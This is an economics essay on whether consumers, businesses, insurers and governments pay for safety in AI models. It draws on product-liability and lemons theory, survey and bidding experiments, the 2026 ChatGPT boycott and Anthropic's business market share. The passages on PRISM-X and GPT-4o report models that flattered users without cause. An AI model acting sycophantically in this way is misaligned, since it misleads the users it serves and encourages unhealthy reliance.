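# Which buyers pay for safety in AI models, and through which channels

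## What counts as paying for safety

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop AI models and sell access to them to individuals, businesses and governments. The models write software, handle customer records and answer medical and legal questions, and they can do damage when they fail or someone misuses them. Making that damage rarer costs developers money, but they often say the spending pays for itself because customers prefer safer products. If that is true, competition will push the industry towards safety; otherwise, the pressure has to come from law, investors or the developers' own convictions.

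Consumers could reward a safer model through their choice of chatbot, companies through their choice of vendor, insurers through their terms for covering AI losses, and governments through their purchasing rules. The same few economic ideas apply to all four.

### Whose losses the safety prevents

A safety property is a feature of a model, or of the service around it, that makes some harm less likely or less severe. Whether buyers will pay for it depends a great deal on who would suffer the harm.

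Buyer-protecting safety benefits the buyer. Examples include an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software instead of only answering questions) that seldom deletes the wrong file, and a service that keeps the customer's documents from leaking. Third-party safety benefits people outside the sale. A model that refuses to help a criminal break into a hospital's network protects the hospital, which may not be a customer. Safeguards that stop a user from getting help with a biological weapon protect nearly everyone, and any one paying customer is a tiny fraction of the people protected.

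Legal scholars have made much the same distinction for ordinary products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued that lawsuits by injured customers add little safety for many widely sold goods, partly because a firm that hurts its customers loses sales anyway, as buyers who think a product is risky avoid it or pay less for it. The argument fails for people they call strangers, whom a firm injures but who never bought anything from it and so have no purchases to withhold. Examples include fishermen after an oil spill and homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes.

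Many safety properties benefit both the buyer and other people. An agent that makes fewer mistakes in a bank's records saves the bank money and spares its account holders distress.

### The forms a payment can take

The simplest way to pay for safety is a price premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for a safer model over one that is otherwise equal. A vendor can also profit from safety by selling more at the same price.

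Buyers may also make safety an entry requirement, which vendors must meet to be considered. For example, a hospital that accepts bids only from vendors with a particular security certificate pays nothing extra for the certificate, but a vendor without one cannot win the contract. This kind of payment is limited, because once every serious vendor meets the requirement, it no longer distinguishes them, and they earn nothing more by exceeding it.

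A lower insurance premium is a more indirect reward for safety. The insurer charges the buyer less for using a safer model, and the vendor gains only if that saving leads the buyer to choose its model.

Buyers can also give up time and convenience for safety. They may wait for a later release, put up with a model that refuses some harmless requests, or approve an agent's actions by hand. None of this appears in the vendor's revenue, but it still counts if the customer accepts it and stays.

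### How much a self-interested buyer will pay

A buyer who looks only to its own interest will pay, at most, the reduction in expected loss that it bears itself. To that one can add whatever it will give for the sake of conscience or reputation. In symbols:

maximum extra payment = s × N × (p₀ − p₁) × L + c

Here N is the number of actions a year, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a harmful error per action with the ordinary and the safer model, L is the loss per error, s is the share of that loss the buyer bears, and c is the amount for conscience and reputation.

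Suppose a firm's AI agents perform 1,000,000 actions a year. An ordinary model makes one harmful error per 10,000 actions, or 100 a year, while a safer model makes one per 20,000, or 50 a year. If each error causes $500 of losses, switching to the safer model avoids $25,000 of losses a year. Suppose also that the firm bears 60% of those losses, and its customers and other outsiders bear the rest. If it considers only its own losses, the firm will pay at most $15,000 more a year for the safer model, or 1.5 cents per action. The vendor earns nothing for preventing the other $10,000 of losses.

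Now suppose the improvement costs the vendor $20,000 to provide. It is worth making because it prevents $25,000 of harm, but this buyer will not cover the cost. A contract or a court could make the buyer bear the whole loss, and the buyer would then pay up to $25,000 for the same improvement.

The formula assumes the buyer is indifferent to risk, but many buyers are not. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) value an AI investment at E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the outcomes, and λ is the investor's aversion to uncertainty. The risk penalty, λσ(X), is small in the example. If errors occur independently, the safer model lowers the standard deviation of the firm's yearly loss from about $3,000 to about $2,100, so with λ at 1 the firm would add about $900 to its $15,000. The penalty matters far more when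 the loss is rare and enormous, such as a leak of every client's file. Even then, it covers only the buyer's own exposure. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that E(X) is a private return, which leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it.

That leaves c as the only part of an unregulated buyer's payment that can go toward third-party safety. It is sometimes above zero. Some shoppers seek out tuna from dolphin-friendly boats even though they don't benefit themselves, and companies fear being linked to a disaster in the news. But one customer's subscription barely changes the odds of a catastrophe, so even conscientious customers may leave it to others to pay.

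### Safety the buyer cannot see

All of this assumes the buyer knows which model is safer. Often it does not, and then even buyer-protecting safety is hard to sell.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained the reason with the used-car market, where the seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") and the buyer does not. In one version of the model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart and must offer one price for all. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, less than the price. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars worth more than that withdraw them, and the average falls again. No car sells, because at any price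 above zero the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price.

AI models do sell, so the extreme case does not literally apply. But a vendor that halves its error rate and cannot prove it still gets only the price of an average model. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about privacy in AI services. Customers who cannot identify careful suppliers cannot reward them, so prices never come to reflect what customers want. *Security Update Labels* (Morgner, Mai and colleagues, 2019), which studies internet-connected household devices, adds that manufacturers may not fully know how secure their own products are. Akerlof's seller knew the car was a lemon, whereas an AI developer may learn of a flaw only after release.

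A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, unlike clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, or wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, with repair services as a typical case. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists now use it in two senses. In the first, the buyer can tell that the problem is fixed but not whether all the work was needed, as with car repairs. In the second, the buyer knows what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with organic food.

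Much of AI safety is like the organic food, in that buyers cannot check it for themselves. A customer whose vendor promises to delete its data cannot look inside the vendor's servers, and a customer will almost never observe how well a model resists a would-be bomb-maker. Error rates are easier to observe, given enough use. Even so, if the invented firm tried the ordinary model on 10,000 actions, it would have about a 37% chance of seeing no harmful errors and might well conclude that the model was flawless. A full year's use would make the difference clear, with 100 errors against 50, but the firm would have that evidence only after buying.

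Akerlof listed institutions that arise to deal with hidden quality, and each has a counterpart in the AI trade. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, as a warranty in an AI contract can. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. Licences and diplomas certify a level of skill, and security certificates are meant to do the same for vendors. When buyers can believe what sellers disclose, the lemons result can even reverse. Athenarium's *Cars and lemons* quotes the economist David Autor on how good products then drive down the price of bad ones, because buyers take silence as a bad sign.

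These remedies are not equally strong. Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 936 participants in which only sellers knew what quality a customer needed. They varied whether sellers had to supply adequate quality (liability), whether sellers had to charge for the quality they supplied (honest billing), whether customers could recognise a seller from earlier rounds (reputation), and whether customers could choose among sellers (competition). Liability made a large difference, while honest billing and reputation made little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but did not stop sellers from supplying inadequate quality. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) had shown that a market can keep experts honest if, among other conditions, customers can verify the work or a liability rule protects them from inadequate treatment. The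 experiment supports the theory on liability much better than on verification.

The result favours warranties over brands for AI, but participants in the experiment found out whether the treatment had worked. If nobody observes whether a seller has kept a promise, such as a promise to delete data, a warranty has force only if an auditor or a leak exposes the breach. Certificates can also be weak, because, as Morgner and colleagues warn about device testing, a manufacturer that picks its own laboratory may pick a quick and lenient one. Reputation depends on customers seeing failures, surviving them and switching sellers, so it protects least against the rarest and worst failures.

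### Measuring a price premium

If a safer model costs more, measuring how much of the difference is payment for safety requires comparing products that differ only in safety. Sellers rarely offer such pairs, so economists use a statistical substitute called the hedonic method.

*Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (Rosen, 1974) set out the theory of hedonic pricing. It treats a product as a bundle of measured characteristics, z₁ to zₙ, and the market price as a function of the whole bundle, p(z₁, …, zₙ). The implicit price of a characteristic is how much the total price rises when that characteristic increases slightly and the others stay the same. Researchers estimate it by regressing the prices of many products on their characteristics. If two AI services had the same speed, test scores and support, but one made half as many errors and cost $11 per thousand tasks instead of $10, the implicit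 price of that improvement would be $1. Each buyer chooses more of a characteristic until its implicit price equals what a little more is worth to that buyer. The estimate therefore reflects how buyers value a small increase at the level they chose, and Rosen warned that economists can learn less about underlying tastes from such data than they commonly suppose.

The method needs characteristics that everyone measures and perceives alike, and many products that combine them differently. The market for leading AI models offers little of either, since there is no agreed scale of safety and a handful of developers sell a modest number of models. Safety and capability are also correlated, because a model that makes fewer harmful errors is, for most purposes, more capable. If the developer with the best reputation for safety also sells one of the strongest models, a regression cannot show whether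 customers are paying for safety or capability.

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how hard it is to tell from revenue whether buyers are paying for safety. Revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered weak by the company's standards. The commentary offers several explanations: customers disliked some of Anthropic's recent models, its Fable model had data-retention issues, a rival model called Astra was impressive, and the season may have been slow. One of these concerns a safety property and two concern capability, but the revenue figure doesn't show how much each mattered.

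Conjoint analysis can separate the effects of a product's attributes on buyers' choices. Researchers show people made-up products whose attributes vary independently, ask which they would buy, and work out from many such choices how much each attribute counts. Morgner and colleagues did this with more than 1,400 people and two kinds of connected device. For the device people saw as risky, how long the maker guaranteed security updates accounted for 31% of the weight in their choices, at least twice as much as any other attribute. For the device they saw as less risky, it accounted for 20%. So people respond to security when a label makes it visible. But the choices were hypothetical, and the security mostly protected the buyers themselves.

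### The case that markets can govern AI

Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that uncertainty about AI risk is a market failure, because businesses hold back from useful systems when they cannot measure what might go wrong. Insurance, auditing, procurement standards and due diligence (the checks an investor makes before committing money) could supply the missing figures. In their proposal, developers would publish standardised information, such as their adversarial testing and spending on safety work, so that insurers, buyers and investors could compare developers. Safer developers would attract capital, get better terms and win more contracts, and rivals would follow their example.

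Moreira Tomei and colleagues offer three precedents, which differ in who stood to lose. Owners of commercial buildings put on new roofs when they faced higher insurance premiums. Zoom, under scrutiny for weak encryption during the pandemic, hired outside security firms and then strengthened its service. In both cases the people paying were protecting their own buildings or calls, and a market can be expected to manage that. The third precedent is the BP oil spill of 2010, which cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements and, at the low point, 55% of its market value. Moreira Tomei and colleagues credit investors with forcing reforms afterwards. But an oil spill is Polinsky and Shavell's textbook case of harm to strangers, and BP's investors had good reason to care because the law made BP pay for other people's losses.

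This is the externality objection. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Better information does not answer the objection. From a certificate proving that a model refuses to help with weapons, the buyer learns of a benefit that goes almost entirely to others. If the same safeguards block some of the buyer's legitimate work, the buyer may prefer the model without them. Moreira Tomei and colleagues accept part of this objection. They do not expect market forces alone to protect society, and they propose using their mechanisms alongside regulation.

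Disclosure to investors has the same limit. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported the filing's warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. A share prospectus is a poor place to look for those wider risks, since its purpose is to inform investors about risks to their own money.

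However, a buyer's share of the loss can vary. Polinsky and Shavell think the case for making firms liable to strangers is stronger than the case for ordinary product liability, because customers will not press firms to protect strangers. But a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, and the worst AI harms could exceed that. A government buying for itself differs from a company because many of the strangers are its own citizens. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a system that does not rely on buyers' willingness to pay for safety. The government would license private regulators and require AI firms to buy oversight from one of them, and the regulators would compete to find the best ways to meet goals the government sets.

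## What consumers say, bid and switch for

Consumers show how much they value safety in surveys, bidding experiments and their choice of chatbot. Survey respondents put no money at stake. Bidders usually risk a little, but in an invented setting. Switching chatbots is a real market choice, but so much else changes at the same time that it is hard to tell why people switched.

### Stated worries and stated prices

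In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), respondents' concern about AI misusing personal information averaged about 73 out of 100, and most would not give a chatbot their data in return for more personalised answers. Yet people who express such concerns often hand over their data anyway, which researchers call the privacy paradox. Erlei and colleagues recount field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for the more private option. They also note that people often demand a lot of money to reveal a fact about themselves but won't pay even a little to protect it.

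*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before, conducted between April and July 2026. Each person considered nine tasks that an AI agent might do, such as booking travel or suggesting a diagnosis from symptoms. For each task, they said how much they trusted the agent, how much they worried about their data, and what they would pay, both as a single fee and per month. The median answers were $10 once and $5 a month, and about 30% of answers were zero. One respondent offered $200,000, which suggests that individual answers are unreliable.

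Trust seems to affect whether people will pay for an agent more than how much they will pay. Each extra point on a five-point trust scale was associated with 45% higher odds of offering a one-time fee and 52% higher odds of offering a monthly one. Among people who would pay something, trust had no detectable effect on the amount, but people offered more when they expected the agent to save them more money.

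Privacy worries, by contrast, did not predict whether someone would pay, but among those who would, each extra point of worry went with a one-time fee about 8% higher. The link with monthly fees was weaker and was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The survey never offered a more private version of the agent, so the result doesn't measure how much people would pay for privacy. People may worry more, and pay more, when a task matters more to them. That explanation fits mental health poorly, because trust was lowest there, privacy worries were among the highest, and 44% of respondents would not pay any one-time fee.

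### Bids for a guarantee

Experimenters often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method to find out how much people would really pay for something. A participant states the most they would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys at the drawn price; otherwise there is no sale. Suppose a guarantee is worth 12 coins to someone. If they bid 20 and the price is 16, they overpay. If they bid 8 and the price is 10, they miss a bargain. Only a bid of 12 avoids both mistakes, so the method is "incentive-compatible", meaning that telling the truth is the best strategy.

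Erlei and colleagues used it with 610 people recruited online, who played a shopping game in which 50 coins were worth $1. Participants could take an ordinary basket of goods worth 20 coins or one personalised by an AI system, worth 35. Personalisation required their data, which might leak to a pricing algorithm that would charge them 30 coins more for a later purchase.

The experiment had six groups. Half of the participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, and half knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. Within each half, one group shared its age, gender and income range, and another shared its measured attitudes to risk, waiting and generosity. A third group also shared age, gender and income range but faced a random surcharge instead of a leak, with the same odds and cost. Comparing this group with the others separates dislike of a leak from dislike of losing money.

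When people knew the odds, about half chose the AI in every group, whether or not a leak was possible. When the odds were vague, 56% chose it in the surcharge group, compared with 42% of those sharing attitudes and 34% of those sharing age, gender and income. The gap between the last two could be chance. People were therefore put off only when a leak was possible and the odds were vague, as they normally are for chatbot users.

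Participants then bid for a label guaranteeing that no leak would happen in a second round, on a new platform with a new AI system. The label could be worth at most 15 coins in money, the difference between the two baskets, and the average bid was close to that, at about 30 cents. People who had chosen the AI in the first round bid 17.7 coins on average, and the rest bid 13.6. Theory predicted the reverse, because people who had already accepted the risk presumably minded it less. In the groups that knew the odds, an AI user who cared only about money faced an average loss of 9 coins (a 30% chance of losing 30), yet the AI users in those groups bid 17.3.

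Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will pay for credible proof of data security, and even overpay. The bids give this conclusion only limited support. Initial bids were about the same in the groups that risked a surcharge instead of a data leak, so at first people were paying to avoid losing money, whatever the cause. Privacy made a difference only later, when bids rose by about 3 coins among participants who learned that their data had leaked, but not among those who learned that they had drawn the surcharge. The experiment also accepted bids from 0 to 30, and the optimal bid was 15, so anyone who chose the midpoint because they had no idea what to bid would look perfectly rational.

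Erlei and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound on what verified labels could achieve. Their label was perfect and participants had every reason to believe it, whereas real labels give weaker guarantees. Apple's privacy labels, for example, do not always match the apps' policies. The harm in the game was also immediate and easy to calculate, while a real leak may do damage years later in ways nobody foresaw.

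### Labels that people can use

Under the label for household devices that Morgner and colleagues proposed in 2019, manufacturers promise less, and their promises are easier to enforce. The manufacturer prints the date until which it will supply security updates and the number of days it will take to fix a reported flaw. A manufacturer that promises nothing has to print that too. No laboratory needs to test the device, and a buyer can claim compensation if a fix comes late. In hypothetical choices, the speed of fixes made up 7% to 25% of the weight in people's decisions, depending on the product, and the update date carried additional weight. People preferred a promise of 10 days to one of 30.

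Not every label works so well. Morgner and colleagues describe a German test of labels showing how long electronic goods would last. Shoppers noticed the lifespan but cared more about price and brand. Another study they cite found that security mattered to buyers of home cameras and thermostats but not to buyers of smart toothbrushes. This research all predates ChatGPT. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of an update date, although a vendor could state how long it keeps conversations.

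The device labels show how a buyer's self-interest can also benefit strangers. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked household devices, attacked parts of the internet's infrastructure. An owner who chooses a camera with long-lasting updates protects their own home, and the same updates make the camera harder to hijack for attacks on others. Customers get no similar benefit from a model's refusal to help with a weapon.

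None of these studies estimates how much consumers would pay for protection against catastrophic misuse. The closest to an ordinary purchase, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), had people choose between pairs of imaginary AI plans or take neither. The plans differed in monthly price and in three aspects of how the service treats its own customers: whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

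### The boycott of ChatGPT

On 27 February 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a Pentagon deal. By the next day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States, and people on social media were urging others to dump ChatGPT.

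*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. On 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day, one-star reviews rose 775% and downloads fell 13%. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on 27 February and 51% on 28 February, and its in-app subscription revenue rose 28% and 25% on those days.

These percentages make the shift look larger than it was. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% that Saturday, but they were only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's, and deleting an app does not cancel a subscription. A popular new product can also cause a jump in revenue like Claude's. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI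 announced GPT-4o in 2024.

Alberto asks in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* how many people would have to join the QuitGPT boycott to noticeably reduce OpenAI's revenue. At $20 a month, a million cancelled subscriptions would cost the company $240 million a year. That is less than 2% of the $12.7 billion in revenue forecast for OpenAI in 2025, and the company has grown since.

Claude kept its gains. The research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked representative samples of US adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The share naming Claude was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. Those figures rest on only 50 to 90 Claude users per survey, and they include no baseline from before the boycott, which was already under way when the first survey began on 3 March. Card data cover a longer period. The Next Web's *Claude is winning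 over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported in late June that the number of US consumers paying for Claude had grown 75% since January, based on the transactions of 28 million people.

It is much less clear that the boycott caused this growth. Lee's figures show Claude rising from 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January to about 20th by 22 February, before Anthropic lost the contract. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* relays a report that consumer spending on Claude was already setting records between January and February. It notes that the surge coincided with both Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisement and news of the Pentagon dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the app market had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, with most of the loss going to Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The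 Next Web adds that, among people studying on their own initiative, demand for courses on Claude was three times that for courses on ChatGPT, and people who take a course in a product presumably want to use it.

So the dispute probably explains the spike in early March and perhaps some of the growth that followed. Ethics seems to explain the switching better than a wish for a safer product, since Claude was the same on Saturday as on Thursday and the disputed limits applied to the military. Bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons mostly protect other people, although some Americans may have feared being watched themselves. Downloads of Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also grew by 9%, against a usual 2%, which is consistent with some people simply wanting to leave OpenAI.

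But Axios also reported that the Defense Department had accepted similar red lines in its deal with OpenAI. If so, the two companies' positions differed less than the public reaction suggested, and some people may have switched to take a side. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, the economist Ara Kharazian suggests that Claude had become "cool", and compares the choice of chatbot to the blue and green message bubbles that show who owns an iPhone. The singer Katy Perry publicly announced her switch. Kharazian's figures cover businesses, so applying his explanation to consumers is a guess. Other explanations are no better supported, because none of the app or card data record why anyone switched.

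### Demand for flattery and fewer limits

Consumers also reward things that safety researchers worry about. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model. The researchers had trained two others further on people's ratings of earlier conversations, one using ratings from a large pool of users and the other with an extra adjustment for each individual. The fourth received a written description of the user.

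Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, from $0 to $10, under the same bidding rule Erlei and colleagues used. The instructions said the researchers would pick one model at random and sell the participant access at cost if the bid was high enough. Participants learned at the end that nobody would get a subscription, and Kirk and colleagues call the bids hypothetical. Some participants also misunderstood the rule, and bids were about 50 cents lower for each practice example in which a participant correctly worked out what a buyer would pay. The average bid was $2.96. Participants bid 43 cents a week more for the individually adjusted model than for the standard one, 33 cents more for the model trained on pooled ratings, and 22 cents less for the one with the written description.

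The two models that drew higher bids were also more sycophantic, meaning they agreed too readily and flattered users without cause. They also acted more like a friend and gave more specific answers. Kirk and colleagues did not test how these traits related to the bids, but they did test how they related to participants' ratings of the conversations, which usually favoured the same model as the bids. With answer length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, and each extra point of specificity with an increase more than twice as large. The extra training had raised sycophancy by only half a point, so flattery accounts for roughly one point of the models' four-to-six-point lead in ratings.

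The participants talked for a few minutes and liked what they heard, but they hadn't asked for flattery and weren't told which model was flattering them. Someone who would choose an honest assistant over a sycophantic one if they could tell the two apart might still rate the sycophantic one higher.

The protests over GPT-4o are a louder example. OpenAI made this model ChatGPT's default in 2024, and in April 2025 it had to withdraw an update that made the model too flattering. When GPT-5 replaced it that August, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements. Many users were furious and called the new models cold and soulless. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash was severe enough that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice,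 and the protests resumed.

For a while, people who wanted GPT-4o, which OpenAI itself considered worse for emotional reliance, had to pay for a subscription. This is about as close as the consumer market has come to a price premium for less safety, though a subscription buys much more than access to one model. Users also objected to more than the loss of flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some protesters had built their work around GPT-4o while others had grown attached to it as a companion, and that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* did not support the complaint that the later models had less empathy.

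There is less evidence of demand for fewer restrictions in general. Musk's company xAI launched Grok with a promise to answer questions that other chatbots refuse, and Fortune put Grok's share of the app market at 15.2% in January 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier. Some users surely came for the looser rules, but Musk also owns the social network X, where anyone with an account can easily use Grok. Market share figures can't separate the effect of the looser rules from the effect of access through X.

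### Why consumers have few ways to pay

Even a consumer who wants to pay for safety will find it hard. Most people use chatbots for free. A free user who switches to a safer rival moves no subscription money and adds to the rival's computing bill. If advertising pays for the free service, the vendor earns more from whatever keeps people talking longer. In *PRISM-X*, the individually adjusted model was among the more flattering ones, and people also wrote slightly more to it.

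Paying customers have more influence, but flat subscriptions reduce it. Suppose two chatbots each cost $20 a month, and a customer thinks the safety of one is worth an extra $2 but has no way to pay it. If the customer already prefers the safer chatbot for other reasons, its vendor gets the same $20 it would have got anyway. If the other chatbot has features worth $3 more to the customer, the safer vendor gets nothing and never learns that it came close. Safety changes which chatbot customers buy only when they are otherwise nearly indifferent between the two.

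Consumers can pay for more than one assistant, but few do. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that only 9% of consumers pay for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor, and that for most of the year fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's users even visited a competitor. Enthusiasts are more likely to use several. The 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a technically minded group, had used 2.8 assistants on average in the past six months. Such people can easily take their sensitive questions to the assistant they consider safest, but under a flat price its vendor then answers more questions for the same money.

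Vendors could avoid some of this problem by charging extra for safety features that protect the buyer, such as a promise never to train on the customer's conversations. They cannot make safeguards against making weapons optional, because the people those safeguards are meant to stop would choose the plan without them.

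## Whether companies pay more for a safer vendor

Anthropic is the natural test of whether businesses pay for safety. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put commercial products ahead of safety, and businesses now buy more from Anthropic than from any other developer. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability" and that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to enterprises.

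If companies' willingness to pay more for a safer vendor explains Anthropic's success, businesses should be paying Anthropic more than they would pay a rival for the same work, and safety should be the reason. The evidence that they pay more is mixed, and there is very little evidence that safety is why.

### Anthropic's share of business customers

The most detailed public data come from Ramp (2026), a US company that provides corporate cards and bill-payment software. Its monthly index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp uses software to read their receipts and invoices, and counts a business as an Anthropic customer in any month in which it pays Anthropic anything. Payments are firmer evidence than survey answers, but the index counts a firm that spends $20 the same as one that spends $20 million. It also misses free use and employees' personal accounts.

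Ramp's customers are not typical of American businesses. Ramp describes them as larger than most US firms and as "high-growth and tech-forward". When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) accepted the criticism that such firms were more likely to buy AI anyway. They probably also write more software than most, which would inflate the share of a vendor known for coding. The index also understates Google's share, because many firms get Gemini as part of an office software package and never pay for it separately.

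In February 2026, 24.4% of businesses in the index paid Anthropic, up from about one in 25 a year earlier. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic had moved ahead in April, with 34.4% of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3%. A month later Ramp changed its method to capture more enterprise spending, and *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gave much higher figures for both companies. Subtracting the post's monthly changes from those figures shows OpenAI still slightly ahead in April, though the post describes Anthropic as "remaining the leader".

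| 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April, old method | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| April, worked back from May | about 38.5% | about 39.6% |
| May, new method | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports the October figures. Anthropic's lead is real but small, and it may have begun a month later than the headlines reported.

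Anthropic's lead in spending is larger. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic received 60.5% of a subset of Ramp's customers' spending on tokens, the short chunks of text that developers use to measure use of their models, and OpenAI received 35.1%. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on API access, which lets a company's own software call models directly, rose from 40% to 55% in a year. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which gives it a reason to favor the company, but Ramp's data also show Anthropic ahead.

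A few hundred buyers account for most of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of it. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52% of the businesses that use either company use both, and 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor. A business that thinks it is overpaying Anthropic can usually move work to OpenAI the same day.

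### Whether Anthropic charges more

The best evidence that buyers pay some premium was published by Ramp in March 2026. Kharazian compared two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and judged them roughly comparable, though Codex was cheaper and arguably better on certain benchmarks. Yet Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between the two companies, and it was so short of computing capacity that it limited use on every plan. When a vendor has to limit use, its price is lower than the market would bear, so the price gap between the two products may have understated how much more buyers would pay for Claude.

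That gap did not last, at least by the crude measure of price per token. In the week ending 25 September, Ramp's customers paid an average of $0.73 per million tokens to Anthropic and $0.80 to OpenAI. Four weeks later they paid $0.61 and $0.46, so Anthropic had gone from 9% cheaper to 33% more expensive. (Ramp's figures for each company's share of spending and of volume imply an October gap of only about 7%, but they show the same reversal.) A premium for a vendor's reputation should not appear and vanish within a month. A change in which models customers use could easily produce such a swing, because each developer sells both cheap and expensive ones.

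Price per token is also a poor guide to what a job costs. Suppose one model charges $0.61 per million tokens and needs 6 million to finish a task, while another charges $0.46 and needs 9 million. The task costs $3.66 on the first and $4.14 on the second, even though the first charges more per token. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Nobody has published a comparison of vendors' cost per completed task for the work businesses actually buy, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic charges more at all.

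Anthropic's customers watch the price. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report based on Ramp's data, says that Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model on general sale, accounted for no more than about 11% of spending on the company's tools by August. Analysts and investors mainly blamed its high price and the ability of older models to do most of the work. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," said Miles Clements of Accel, which has invested nearly $1 billion in Anthropic. Fable had other problems, including a forced withdrawal soon after its launch and a disputed data-retention rule. Still, these buyers had already chosen Anthropic, with whatever reputation for safety it has, and many of them chose its cheaper models.

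Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported the same worry in June. It quoted an early Anthropic investor who said companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude, and it repeated a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

### Why businesses choose Claude

Coding ability is the best-supported explanation for Anthropic's growth. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Spending also depends heavily on Claude Code use. According to Anthropic's own figures, as reported by SaaStr, enterprise users who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much. Menlo dates the boom in AI agents to Anthropic's release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and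 Anthropic grew fastest among businesses in the months after that release.

Kharazian objects that Codex was about as good. If so, coding ability explains why businesses buy coding agents but not why they choose this one over Codex. The comparison with Codex relies on benchmarks, though, and an engineer who works with an agent all day may notice differences that benchmarks miss. In that case, businesses that look loyal are choosing it because it is the better tool.

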